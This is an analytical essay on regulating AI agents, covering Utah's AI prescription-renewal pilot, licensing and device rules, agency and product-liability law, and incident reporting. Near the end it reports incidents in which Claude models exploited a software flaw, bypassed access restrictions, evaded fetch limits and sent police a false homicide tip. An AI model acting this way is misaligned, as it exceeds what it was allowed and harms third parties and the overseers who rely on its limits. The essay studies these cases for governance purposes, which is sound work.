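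Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 physicians treat 2,000 patients each, and every physician has a 1% chance of holding a dangerous false belief about dosing. About ten physicians will hold it, which puts 20,000 patients at risk. If a single model treats all two million patients and has the same 1% chance, the average number at risk is still 20,000, but the actual number is either zero or two million.

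The same fact makes testing more productive. A developer can run 30,000 simulated cases on each version, which no medical board could do for every applicant, and the results apply to every copy. A correction also reaches every copy, while the ten mistaken physicians would each have to learn of their error. If testing cut the chance of the false belief to 0.1%, the expected number of patients at risk would fall to 2,000, a tenth of the figure for the physicians, though the worst case would still be two million.

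Copies of the same model may still perform differently in different hospitals. Bergman gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital system, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. This supports Bressman and colleagues' plan for each health system to test a licensed model on its own patients before granting it privileges.

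The analogy is weakest for suspension. When a board suspends one physician, colleagues can usually absorb the patients. A model that managed blood pressure for two million people would make about a million dose changes a month. Physicians who took over these decisions at five minutes each would need 83,000 hours a month, the full working time of about 500 people. The developer would know that a regulator would hesitate to suspend the model for this reason.

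The Cicero bill requires a "Wind-Down and Continuity Plan" in case a company fails or loses its licence. The plan's specific requirements cover moving patient data to another custodian within 72 hours, the cost of the transfer and continued liability insurance, but not having clinicians ready to take over. A better plan would name those clinicians and limit how many patients could depend on one model. Regulators could also suspend a single function, much as a medical board can bar a physician from prescribing controlled drugs. They could order a return to an earlier version of the model, which has no counterpart for a physician.

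### Designs without a practitioner's licence

Better device rules could also provide much of what licensing offers. In *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Freyer and colleagues suggest that regulators could extend enforcement discretion to some agents in the short term. Later, regulators could offer voluntary alternative routes that rely more on data from use, and return companies that abused them to the ordinary route. The paper also considers a longer-term system in which agents gain autonomy through structured training, as health professionals do, but it does not propose licensing today's agents.

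One advantage of adapting device rules is that the FDA already has engineers, reporting rules and power over manufacturers, all of which a new licensing board would lack at first. The AMA also favours risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. But adapted device rules would not make an AI agent a lawful prescriber, so an agent that renewed prescriptions on its own would also need a change in prescribing law. Relying on enforcement discretion for autonomous dosing also seems unwise, since it would remove scrutiny where errors are most dangerous.

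Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants a separate regulatory system for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb argues that Congress should neither leave these models unregulated nor treat them as commercial devices. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

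The case for Gottlieb's plan is that an academic centre has its own patients' records, clinicians who can check the output and no product to sell. It can also correct a model quickly when local results are poor. But a centre that judges its own model has a conflict of interest, so the framework would need outside review. The framework would not cover the blood-pressure agent, because a company sells it to clinics. If a university built a similar agent, it would be hard to say when sharing it with other hospitals turned it into a commercial product.

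### A licence for the blood-pressure agent

The draft below assumes that the FDA has authorised the dosing function and that a new law lets a licensed AI service prescribe. The drugs and limits are examples, and specialists would have to set the real ones.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Holder | The agent's maker, with a named medical director; each clinic decides which licensed functions to use |
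| Patients | Consenting adults whose high blood pressure a physician has diagnosed, except those who are pregnant, on dialysis or taking lithium |
| Permitted acts | Adjust named drugs within limits that a physician set for the patient, renew them for up to three months, and order potassium and kidney tests |
| Referral | The agent sends any new symptom, implausible reading or abnormal test result to a physician |
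| Retesting | Every year, and before any change to the foundation model or the dosing rules |
| Records | The maker keeps all inputs, outputs and version numbers for as long as a patient could sue |
| Backup | The clinics keep enough physician time available to take over every dose change and renewal |

Supervision would loosen in three stages:

1. The agent treats 500 patients for two months, and physicians approve every action before it takes effect.
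2. It treats all 10,000 patients, but physicians still approve every dose change, renewal and test order.
3. It acts alone within its scope, while physicians review flagged actions and a small random sample.

To reach the third stage, the maker should show that the agent proposes a dangerous dose less than once in 10,000 dose changes. That requires about 30,000 dose changes with no dangerous proposals. With 500 patients, the agent would change only 250 doses a month, so this would take ten years. With 10,000 patients, it would take six months, or about eight if outcomes for the same patient had a correlation of 0.1. Physicians could miss dangerous proposals, so the clinics should also plant known errors in the queue. Reviewing the dose changes and renewals would take nearly three full-time physicians.

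In the third stage, the agent should stop changing doses as soon as reviewers confirm four serious dosing errors within three months. Suppose reviewers find 60% of these errors. If the agent made errors at the promised rate, reviewers would find about 0.9 in three months on average, with roughly a 1% chance of finding four or more. If it made errors at ten times that rate, they would find the fourth after about 40 days on average, by which time the agent would have made about seven.

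The regulator should also suspend the dosing function if the maker changes the foundation model without retesting it, loses records or hides an error. The clinics should lose the function if their reviewers keep approving the planted errors or if the backup physicians are unavailable.

Suspension would normally return the agent to the second stage instead of switching it off. Patients would stay on their current doses while physicians took over, which is usually safe for a few days in hypertension. Warnings about dangerous readings would continue. If the fault also affected the warnings, the clinics would have to contact patients directly.

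The first two stages do not require a practitioner's licence, because a physician approves every prescription. The maker could begin them under current law once the FDA had authorised the device. A state would then have evidence from 10,000 of its own patients before it decided whether to allow the third stage.

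## Letting AI systems prescribe in a state trial

Utah is testing AI prescribing without licensing any software as a practitioner. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic start using an AI system to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, with a physician reviewing every renewal at first. To allow this, the state promised not to enforce some of its laws against the company, a method it calls *regulatory mitigation*.

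### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive particular rules so that companies in any industry could test AI products. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the waiver programme is for products without a "good regulatory pathway" under current state law.

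The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms of the trial. Although it is titled a draft, all the parties signed it in October 2025. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription within the agreed limits. It also promises not to discipline a clinician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the clinician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. Elsewhere, a physician who let software prescribe under their licence in this way could face disciplinary proceedings before a medical board.

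These promises bind only the Division. Injured patients and other parts of the state government can still sue Doctronic, and federal law applies in full. The Office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Regulatory mitigation lets a state test software before it has to define a new kind of practitioner, and stop quickly if the trial goes badly. Its main weakness is that the Office both negotiates the trial and judges the results. The state says it has no financial interest in any company, but an agency that has announced a national first presumably wants the trial to succeed.

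### What the AI may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including about 30 for high blood pressure, as well as antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Doctronic also left out injectables.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. It then asks the patient if the drug is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system.

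Physician review decreases over three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check 10% of cases in the second phase. But the signed agreement requires them to check every case, though the Office can amend the agreement in writing.

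The agreement lists several measures of performance, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach before it moves to the next phase. One of the measures, the share of requests the AI approves, is a poor guide to safety because a system can raise it by renewing drugs for patients it should have sent to a physician.

The pilot was still in phase one in about August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare, and there appears to be no later report that it has entered phase two. Its twelve months began when the agreement was signed, so they ended in late October unless the Office granted the one extension the agreement allows. Utah does not appear to have announced an extension, so it is unclear whether the pilot is still running.

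### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. Both Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they would look like this:

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | The first physician agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
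| | The first physician wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Passed the case to a physician (28%) | The physician agreed that this was appropriate (69% of these) | 193 |
| | The physician thought it overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

In some accounts, physicians agreed with the AI 97% of the time instead of 91%. The first physician accepted 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

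The lower agreement rate is better to quote. Fierce Healthcare describes a second review only for cases in which the first physician had doubts, so that review could only raise the rate. Second physicians would probably have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first physicians accepted if they had reviewed those too.

The same percentages give a rough estimate of the share of problems the AI caught. If the first physician was always right, 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more attention (193 + 65), and the AI flagged 193 of them, or 75%. If a renewal was fine whenever either physician accepted it, the AI caught about 90% of the problems. The press accounts focus on agreement and include neither figure.

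Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither article gives the number of cases. Phase one was due to end after 250 patients, so there may have been fewer than that, although the state could have extended the phase. The Office has started an independent review, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the physician would see the same incomplete history and probably agree with the AI. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the AI gathered good histories.

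About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing a "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, which the Office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

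### The medical board's request for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter from 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

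The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They pointed out that the board is advisory, and invited it to review the data and comment on future proposals. Boyd later told Fierce Healthcare that the Office and the board had set up a joint working group.

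The state's answer is good for phase one but does not address the later phases, when a patient could receive the drug before any physician had seen the request. The board describes refills as they should be done, but according to the state's policy memo, covering clinicians in ordinary clinics often work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. If that is the alternative, an AI system that asks every patient about side effects might be an improvement, but the pilot has no comparison group to test this.

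The American College of Physicians (2026) shares the board's concern, and in June it urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Hooper Lundy expects that similar disputes between agencies could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have comparable programmes.

### Access to health records

Critics also objected that the AI could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop the drug.

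The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considered three options:

- **A:** Doctronic must obtain the patient's record or give the patient a free telehealth appointment before it can renew the drug.
- **B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these steps, but patients can decline both and give a reason.
- **C:** Nothing changes.

The Office recommended option B. It reasoned that a strict rule might exclude many of the people the pilot could help most, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also noted that pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills using dispensing records alone. However, it acknowledged in the memo that a long-term record matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have.

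The memo's case for option B relies partly on the claim that the drug list leaves out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. This is doubtful because the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the memo itself mentions kidney tests for patients on metformin and thyroid tests as useful information that a record would supply. It would be safer to require a record or a recent test result for drugs like these and use option B for the rest.

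The Office proposed tighter rules for some drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. That may be why Fierce Healthcare counts 191 drugs instead of 192. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about 90 days. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

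According to the memo, Doctronic's terms of service also denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher, had raised the question of liability in March. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, but according to TechTarget, Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

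Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company expands a product after the first careful review. Doctronic's founders have told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add more drugs and could tune the system to approve more requests. Either change might be justified, but the evidence from phase one would not cover it.

### "Doctor, not device"

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls Doctronic's system the first AI to prescribe routine refills legally. In it, Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the mitigation law, says that the partnership reinforces the principle of "doctor, not device", meaning that automation should support human judgement. The principle fits phase one, but in phase three at least nine in ten renewals would be issued without a physician seeing them.

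The slogan also does not affect federal law, under which the software is probably a device. In phase one, Doctronic could argue that the software falls under the exclusion for decision support, if the reviewing physicians can independently check the basis of each recommendation. From phase two, prescriptions would go to the pharmacy before a physician had seen them, so that argument would fail.

Software that decides whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner has a medical purpose, whatever its maker calls the task. Doctronic might argue that renewing a prescription is clerical work, and its proposal to the state describes refills as "repetitive administrative tasks". But the same proposal says that the AI's questioning "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow".

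The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This helps Doctronic but gives it little protection, because the agency could later decide to intervene. Pharmacists also have reason to worry about the later phases. Federal law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and a court might not accept that a prescriber issued one if they were named on it but never saw the request.

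### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and approved an AI system from Nolla Health that can start a treatment. The one-year pilot offers topical acne drugs (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Prices start at $4.99 a month, and physician review has three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

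Issuing a first prescription is harder than renewing one. Before a patient uses Doctronic's AI, a clinician has already diagnosed the condition and chosen a drug. Nolla's AI has to help with both decisions, and it might mistake rosacea for acne. The harm from a wrong acne cream is usually limited to irritated skin and lost time, with a few exceptions, such as tazarotene, which patients should not use in pregnancy. Doctronic's AI can do more damage because it renews drugs for the heart and blood.

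The Office seems to have learned from its first agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's twelve months when the product launches, whereas Doctronic lost more than two months between signing and launch. Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm caused by its AI's output, and it must show the Office its terms of service before launch. The agreement also provides for outside auditors, whom the Office vets, to examine the data.

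Utah's programme is growing quickly. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists further pilots by the companies Legion and August AI, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

### What the Doctronic pilot can show about safety

The review phases are a sensible precaution, but they involve too few patients to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the 3/*n* rule for trials with no observed harm. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the limit would be 0.24%. At that rate, 24 patients would be seriously harmed if the pilot grew to 10,000.

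Even these limits are too lenient. In phase one, physicians stop bad renewals before they reach the pharmacy, so a clean record reflects the work of the AI and the physicians together. Utah should also publish how many of the blocked renewals would have been dangerous. The record may also miss some harm, because Doctronic only has to report the bad outcomes it learns of, and a patient who collapses a month after a renewal may never tell the company.

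### What a better trial would measure

A better trial would first test whether the AI misses warning signs. For each patient, an independent clinician would take a new history, read the medical record and check recent tests, without seeing the AI's decision. This would catch mistakes that the current reviews cannot. A patient who keeps asking for new albuterol inhalers, for example, may have worsening asthma, and a quick renewal might delay the treatment they need.

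Suppose 5% of patients have a serious reason not to renew their drug. Of the first 250 patients, 12 or 13 would have one. Even if the AI identified all 12, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases, the trial would need about 60 of them with no misses, which would require roughly 1,200 patients in total. Utah's first two phases would be just large enough if the clinicians assessed every patient independently.

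The trial should also have a comparison group, because some of Doctronic's users might have renewed their prescriptions anyway. The argument for the pilot is that people stop taking their medicine when renewals are slow or expensive, and the state cites an estimate that 125,000 people in the United States die each year from not taking drugs as prescribed. The state could randomly assign volunteers to the AI or to a free telehealth renewal, then compare how many days each group went without their drugs, how well their conditions were controlled and how often they went to hospital.

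That would take more patients than phase one, but still a practical number. If 20% of people normally go without their drug for over a week, and the AI cuts this to 15%, a trial with 900 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Differences in serious harm would be much harder to detect. Utah has scheduled most of its outcome measures for the later phases, so if the pilot ends in phase one, the state may never learn whether patients benefited.

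The blood-pressure agent could renew amlodipine or lisinopril under terms like Doctronic's, but it could not change a dose. Even if Utah wrote a new agreement that allowed dose changes, 1,250 patients would be too few to test the agent in the time Doctronic's agreement allows, which is at most two years with the extension. At the agent's usual rate, they would produce about 625 dose changes a month, so it would take four years to reach the 30,000 needed to support a claim that its error rate is below one in 10,000.

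## Using the two categories for AI agents outside medicine

Utah could set up its prescribing trial quickly because medicine already had most of what the trial needed, including a list of drugs, physicians to review renewals and a state division that polices licences. Few other fields have all of these, and two common kinds of AI agent illustrate the difficulty this creates. A *coding agent* writes, tests and changes software, often with permission to run commands on a company's computers. A *purchasing agent* compares offers, places orders and pays for them on behalf of a person or business.

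### What each category depends on

Device regulation needs a bounded purpose, an identifiable maker and measurable failures. A regulator that doesn't know what a product is for can't choose the tests. If there is no identifiable maker, nobody has to run those tests, report failures or pay for harm. If people can't recognise a failure, trials and incident reports will reveal little.

A practitioner licence needs a defined profession, a shared standard of conduct and a body that can discipline members. The definition specifies which acts require a licence. The standard lets a colleague or a court judge a decision that turned out badly. The disciplinary body can take away a licence that a member needs to earn a living.

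| Condition | Coding agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded purpose | Usually not | Yes, if the user limits sellers, goods and spending |
| Identifiable maker | Usually, but less clear if a customer builds it on a freely available model | Usually |
| Measurable failures | Partly: tests find broken code but miss many security flaws | Mostly: wrong items and prices appear on invoices |
| Defined profession | No | No, for ordinary goods |
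| Shared standard of conduct | Partly: there are security standards, but most are voluntary | Partly: the law sets duties for people who buy on another's behalf |
| Body that can discipline | No | No, for ordinary goods |

The coding agent fits the device category badly because its purpose is broad. The same product can build a recipe website, the dosing function of a medical device or a tool for breaking into computers. Regulators can partly address this by regulating what the agent produces. If a coding agent wrote the dosing function of the blood-pressure agent, the device's maker would still have to verify and validate that code, but most software has no regulator to require this.

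The coding agent fits the practitioner category even less well, because anyone may write software. The US council that sets engineering licence exams decided to drop its software engineering exam after five sittings drew only 81 candidates. American courts have also mostly refused to recognise "computer malpractice" as a claim.

An AI purchasing agent fits the device category fairly well, because a company can restrict it to office supplies, approved sellers and $500 an order, then check the invoices. But an agent that steadily favoured sellers who paid its maker a commission would be hard to catch, since each order would look normal. A human buyer who favoured sellers in return for a commission would breach the duty of loyalty under agency law.

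### Agency law

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as an employee who buys supplies for a company. The person or company they act for is the *principal*. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard US definition, under which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software can't consent, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense.

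Much of agency law is useful anyway. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), the law provides a way to decide whether an agent had authority to do something its principal never specified. Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to replace a broken printer by Friday. Paying $30 for express delivery is probably within its authority, but signing a three-year lease is not. The paper also cites the rule that to control an agent, a principal must be able to assess its work, give it instructions and end its authority. A maker can enable this with readable logs, adjustable limits and an off switch.

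Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is less optimistic. Kolt uses agency law to identify three problems: the agent may know things the principal doesn't, it has discretion that is hard to define in advance, and it may not act in the principal's interest. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which Kolt thinks might not work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. A company can give a human buyer a bonus and report a corrupt one to the police, but neither is likely to influence software in the same way.

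*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, objects that this debate relies heavily on common law and leaves out civil law and other legal systems, so it offers limited guidance to a regulator in France or Japan.

In the United States, statutes already determine whether a user has to pay for an ordinary purchase made by an AI agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A user whose agent orders the wrong printer will therefore often have to pay the seller, and would need to bring a separate claim against the agent's maker to recover the price.

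### Harm without intention

In some areas of law, including much of criminal law, liability depends on what a person intended. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) warns that this could shield companies, because current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. Ayres and Balkin recommend objective standards, under which liability depends on whether conduct was reasonable rather than on intent. In their view, the responsible parties are people and companies, not the programs.

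The problem became pressing in 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human perpetrators. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

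Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the legal concept of intention but adapt it to AI. They point to experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed new strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. They do not think this requires making the system a legal person. Ayres and Balkin's approach seems better for compensating victims, who need not care what the software intended. Gervais and Nay's may be more useful for wrongs such as fraud, which are hard to define without some idea of purpose.

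Giving an AI agent legal personhood would not make it accountable in the way a practitioner is, either. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), looks at two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In every case, the law worked through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it. A legislature that wanted to license agents would do better to require a named human officeholder than to give the software legal status.

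Another option is to build a professional's duties into the product. A pharmacist must refuse an unlawful order even from a paying customer. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) similarly want developers to design agents that obey human laws even when a user asks them not to. This approach is attractive because it needs no disciplinary body, and a developer can test whether an agent complies. It works best for clear prohibitions. It is harder to apply to questions such as whether an agent may collect data from a public website, which can depend on the country, the site's terms and unsettled case law.

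### Approving models before release

If a coding agent's purpose is too broad to regulate, a regulator could approve the underlying model instead. Andrew Tutt proposed something similar in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), arguing that criminal law and lawsuits would be inadequate for regulating complex algorithms. His proposed agency would classify algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm. It could keep dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and restrict their use afterwards.

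Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and found several pitfalls. The product is hard to define because developers keep modifying models and building other systems on them. Regulators may not know which harms to test for, let alone how likely they are. Many companies share the work of building and deploying a system. The risks can also spread. A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, but a security flaw written by a coding agent could be copied into thousands of other programs.

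Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They think regulators could learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but it too recommends several preparatory steps before regulators apply it to the most advanced models.

The objection about defining the product seems most serious for coding agents. The FDA can check whether UpDoc calculates insulin doses correctly, but no comparable check covers everything a coding model might do. A regulator could still test a model for a few specific dangers, such as the ability to break into computers, and require safeguards if it finds them. A model that passed these tests could still write very bad software. Senate negotiators have considered a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that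 would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

### What courts and legislatures have chosen

American courts and legislators have mostly treated AI systems as products. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked for months with characters on the company's app. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product.

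The court distinguished the app's content from its design. Courts don't generally treat words or ideas as products, but Garcia also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, let them report problems or let them exclude indecent content, and that it gave its characters human mannerisms. The court ruled on 21 May 2025 that the app was a product insofar as her claims arose from such defects. It cited an earlier Florida case in which a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver.

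*Garcia* has limited authority because the court had to assume at that early stage that the allegations were true, and the parties later settled on confidential terms, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Its reasoning should still extend easily to agents that act, because a coding agent that deletes a customer's database has done more than express an idea. The larger obstacle to applying product liability to agents is that most of the harm from a bad purchasing agent is financial. US product liability law usually does not cover purely financial harm, and neither does the EU's new directive.

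Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. Air Canada tried a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal in 2024, suggesting that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Under AB 316, the injured person still has to prove a claim such as negligence, and the company can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, so AB 316's future may depend on how Congress words any final bill.

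The proposed *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would explicitly make AI systems products under federal law. Several of its terms would suit agents:

- It covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm.
- A product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily disown them.
- If the developer does not specify an intended use, a court would infer one from the target market and the method of distribution.
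- A customer that deploys the system could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

The bill does less about companies that deploy agents carelessly. A company that deployed a coding agent would otherwise be liable under the bill only if it substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. If the company carelessly gave the agent permission to delete customer records and the agent deleted them, the customers would probably have to rely on state law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

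Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. The National Law Review notes that it would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier, which could raise questions of fairness. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026, and it appears not to have advanced since. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

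Newer proposals focus on people who never chose to use the agent, such as the owner of a hacked website. At the September hearing, Hawley said of agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product". *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Neither bill appears to have passed, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) suggests that existing law may give no clear answer on who is responsible.

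### Reporting incidents outside medicine

On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes what its Claude models had done on real websites and servers. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages it could fetch. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

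Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the instructions barred purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general.

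The model sent the tip on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They put the delay at two months and called it "unacceptable".

None of the main reporting regimes would clearly have required Anthropic to report the tip:

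| Rules | What the company must report | Usual deadline after it learns of the event | Would the false tip count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | 30 days | No, because it did not involve a medical device |
| California's SB 53, for developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not |
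| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights duties | 15 days, or less for the worst events | No, because the model was not a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Probably not |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems outside regulated products do not start until December 2027, and most ordinary coding and purchasing agents are not on its high-risk list. Both laws leave out most of what these agents are likely to do wrong.

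The device rules cover more near misses because they include dangerous malfunctions. An equivalent rule for agents would be more likely to cover the false tip, because a similar message that got past the spam filter might lead police to waste days or suspect an innocent person.

A shorter deadline alone would not have helped much, because each deadline starts only when the company learns of the event. Anthropic's earlier report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows how long that can take. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January.

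Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four cases and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work, so some automated review is unavoidable. As with the blood-pressure agent, people should also check a small random sample, here of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

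A good reporting rule for agents would therefore require companies to search for incidents. A 30-day deadline for screening an agent's external actions, for example, would have given Anthropic until 17 August to find the tip. The rule should also require companies to notify the affected organisation promptly. The police could have deleted a false tip in August, but a regulator in Sacramento or Brussels could have done little with it.

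### Which medical mechanisms transfer

A defined use works best for agents outside medicine when the maker enforces it through the agent's permissions. In medicine, the manufacturer's statement of intended use has legal force, but a coding agent's label will not stop it from deleting a database, so the agent should have access only to the files and commands it needs. The Philadelphia case also suggests listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not, because Anthropic's list of prohibitions was sensible but incomplete.

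Change plans are also easy to use outside medicine. The maker of a purchasing agent can list the updates it expects to make, set pass marks for a fixed set of tests, and run those tests before each release. There is usually no regulator to approve the plan, so a large customer should write it into the contract. Consumers lack the bargaining power to do this and would need a law or an independent certifier.

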